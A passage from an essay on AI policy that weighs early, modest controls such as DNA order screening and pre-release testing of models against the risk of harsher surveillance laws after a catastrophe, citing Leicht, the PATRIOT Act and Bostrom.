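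A severe epidemic would kill people long before a new vaccine reached them, and defences take years to build. Waiting for proof that AI helps attackers would therefore be a mistake, even though the help may still be small. It makes sense to screen DNA orders now and to require developers to test models for dangerous biological abilities before publishing their weights, since neither measure requires reading anyone's conversations.

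### Whether a disaster would bring worse surveillance

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes the conflict between security and liberty as a slow ratchet. In *Locked Down* (2026), Leicht observes that security officials see powerful AI in everyone's hands as a threat to the state, and that their questions are fair. They ask, for example, whether somebody could train out a model's safeguards once a company publishes its weights. Companies can usually promise only that misuse will be difficult or take time, which will not satisfy a frightened politician. Liberals reply, also reasonably, that government control would concentrate power.

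Leicht expects the security side to win most of the time. Unlike the encryption of the 1990s, AI depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. Each incident produces an excessive restriction, then only a partial retreat. The Fable episode followed that pattern, since Anthropic's promise of earlier access to new models outlasted the order. Leicht thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking.

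On this account, the worst time to write a law is straight after a disaster. Leicht cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. Kapoor and Narayanan mention an older case, in which terrorist bombings after the invention of dynamite contributed to an expansion of FBI surveillance.

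Leicht therefore wants people who dislike surveillance to propose gentler controls early. Congress could pass a modest law before the next crisis, independent evaluators could test models so that intelligence agencies do not have to, and civilian agencies and whistleblowers could keep decisions from being made entirely in classified meetings. Developers of open-weight models could study how to remove dangerous abilities without weakening the rest of the model. Bostrom similarly argues that building a careful surveillance system in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

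Disasters do not always lead to harsh laws, though. Canada responded to the Tumbler Ridge shootings by proposing that AI companies disclose their rules for alerting the police, without requiring them to report anyone. Congress narrowed Feinstein's bill. A catastrophe that killed thousands would create far more pressure than either case did. But the response would still depend on what officials had ready, and a government that already kept a register of everyone who downloads AI models would probably use it.

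Early controls reduce surveillance overall only if

surveillance cost of the control < reduction in the chance of a disaster × surveillance cost of the reaction

Suppose a disaster would lead to ten years of monitoring everyone's AI use, and that checking DNA buyers for ten years would reduce privacy by a hundredth as much. The checks would be justified on privacy grounds alone if they lowered the chance of the disaster over that decade by more than one percentage point. They might also save lives, which would be a much larger benefit.

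The same reasoning does not support monitoring AI users now to avoid monitoring them later. Monitoring them now would reduce privacy as much as monitoring them after a disaster, so it could be worthwhile only if it prevented a disaster that was otherwise certain. People who favour it have to justify it by the lives it would save, and to show that screening, repairs and medical preparation could not save those lives with less surveillance.
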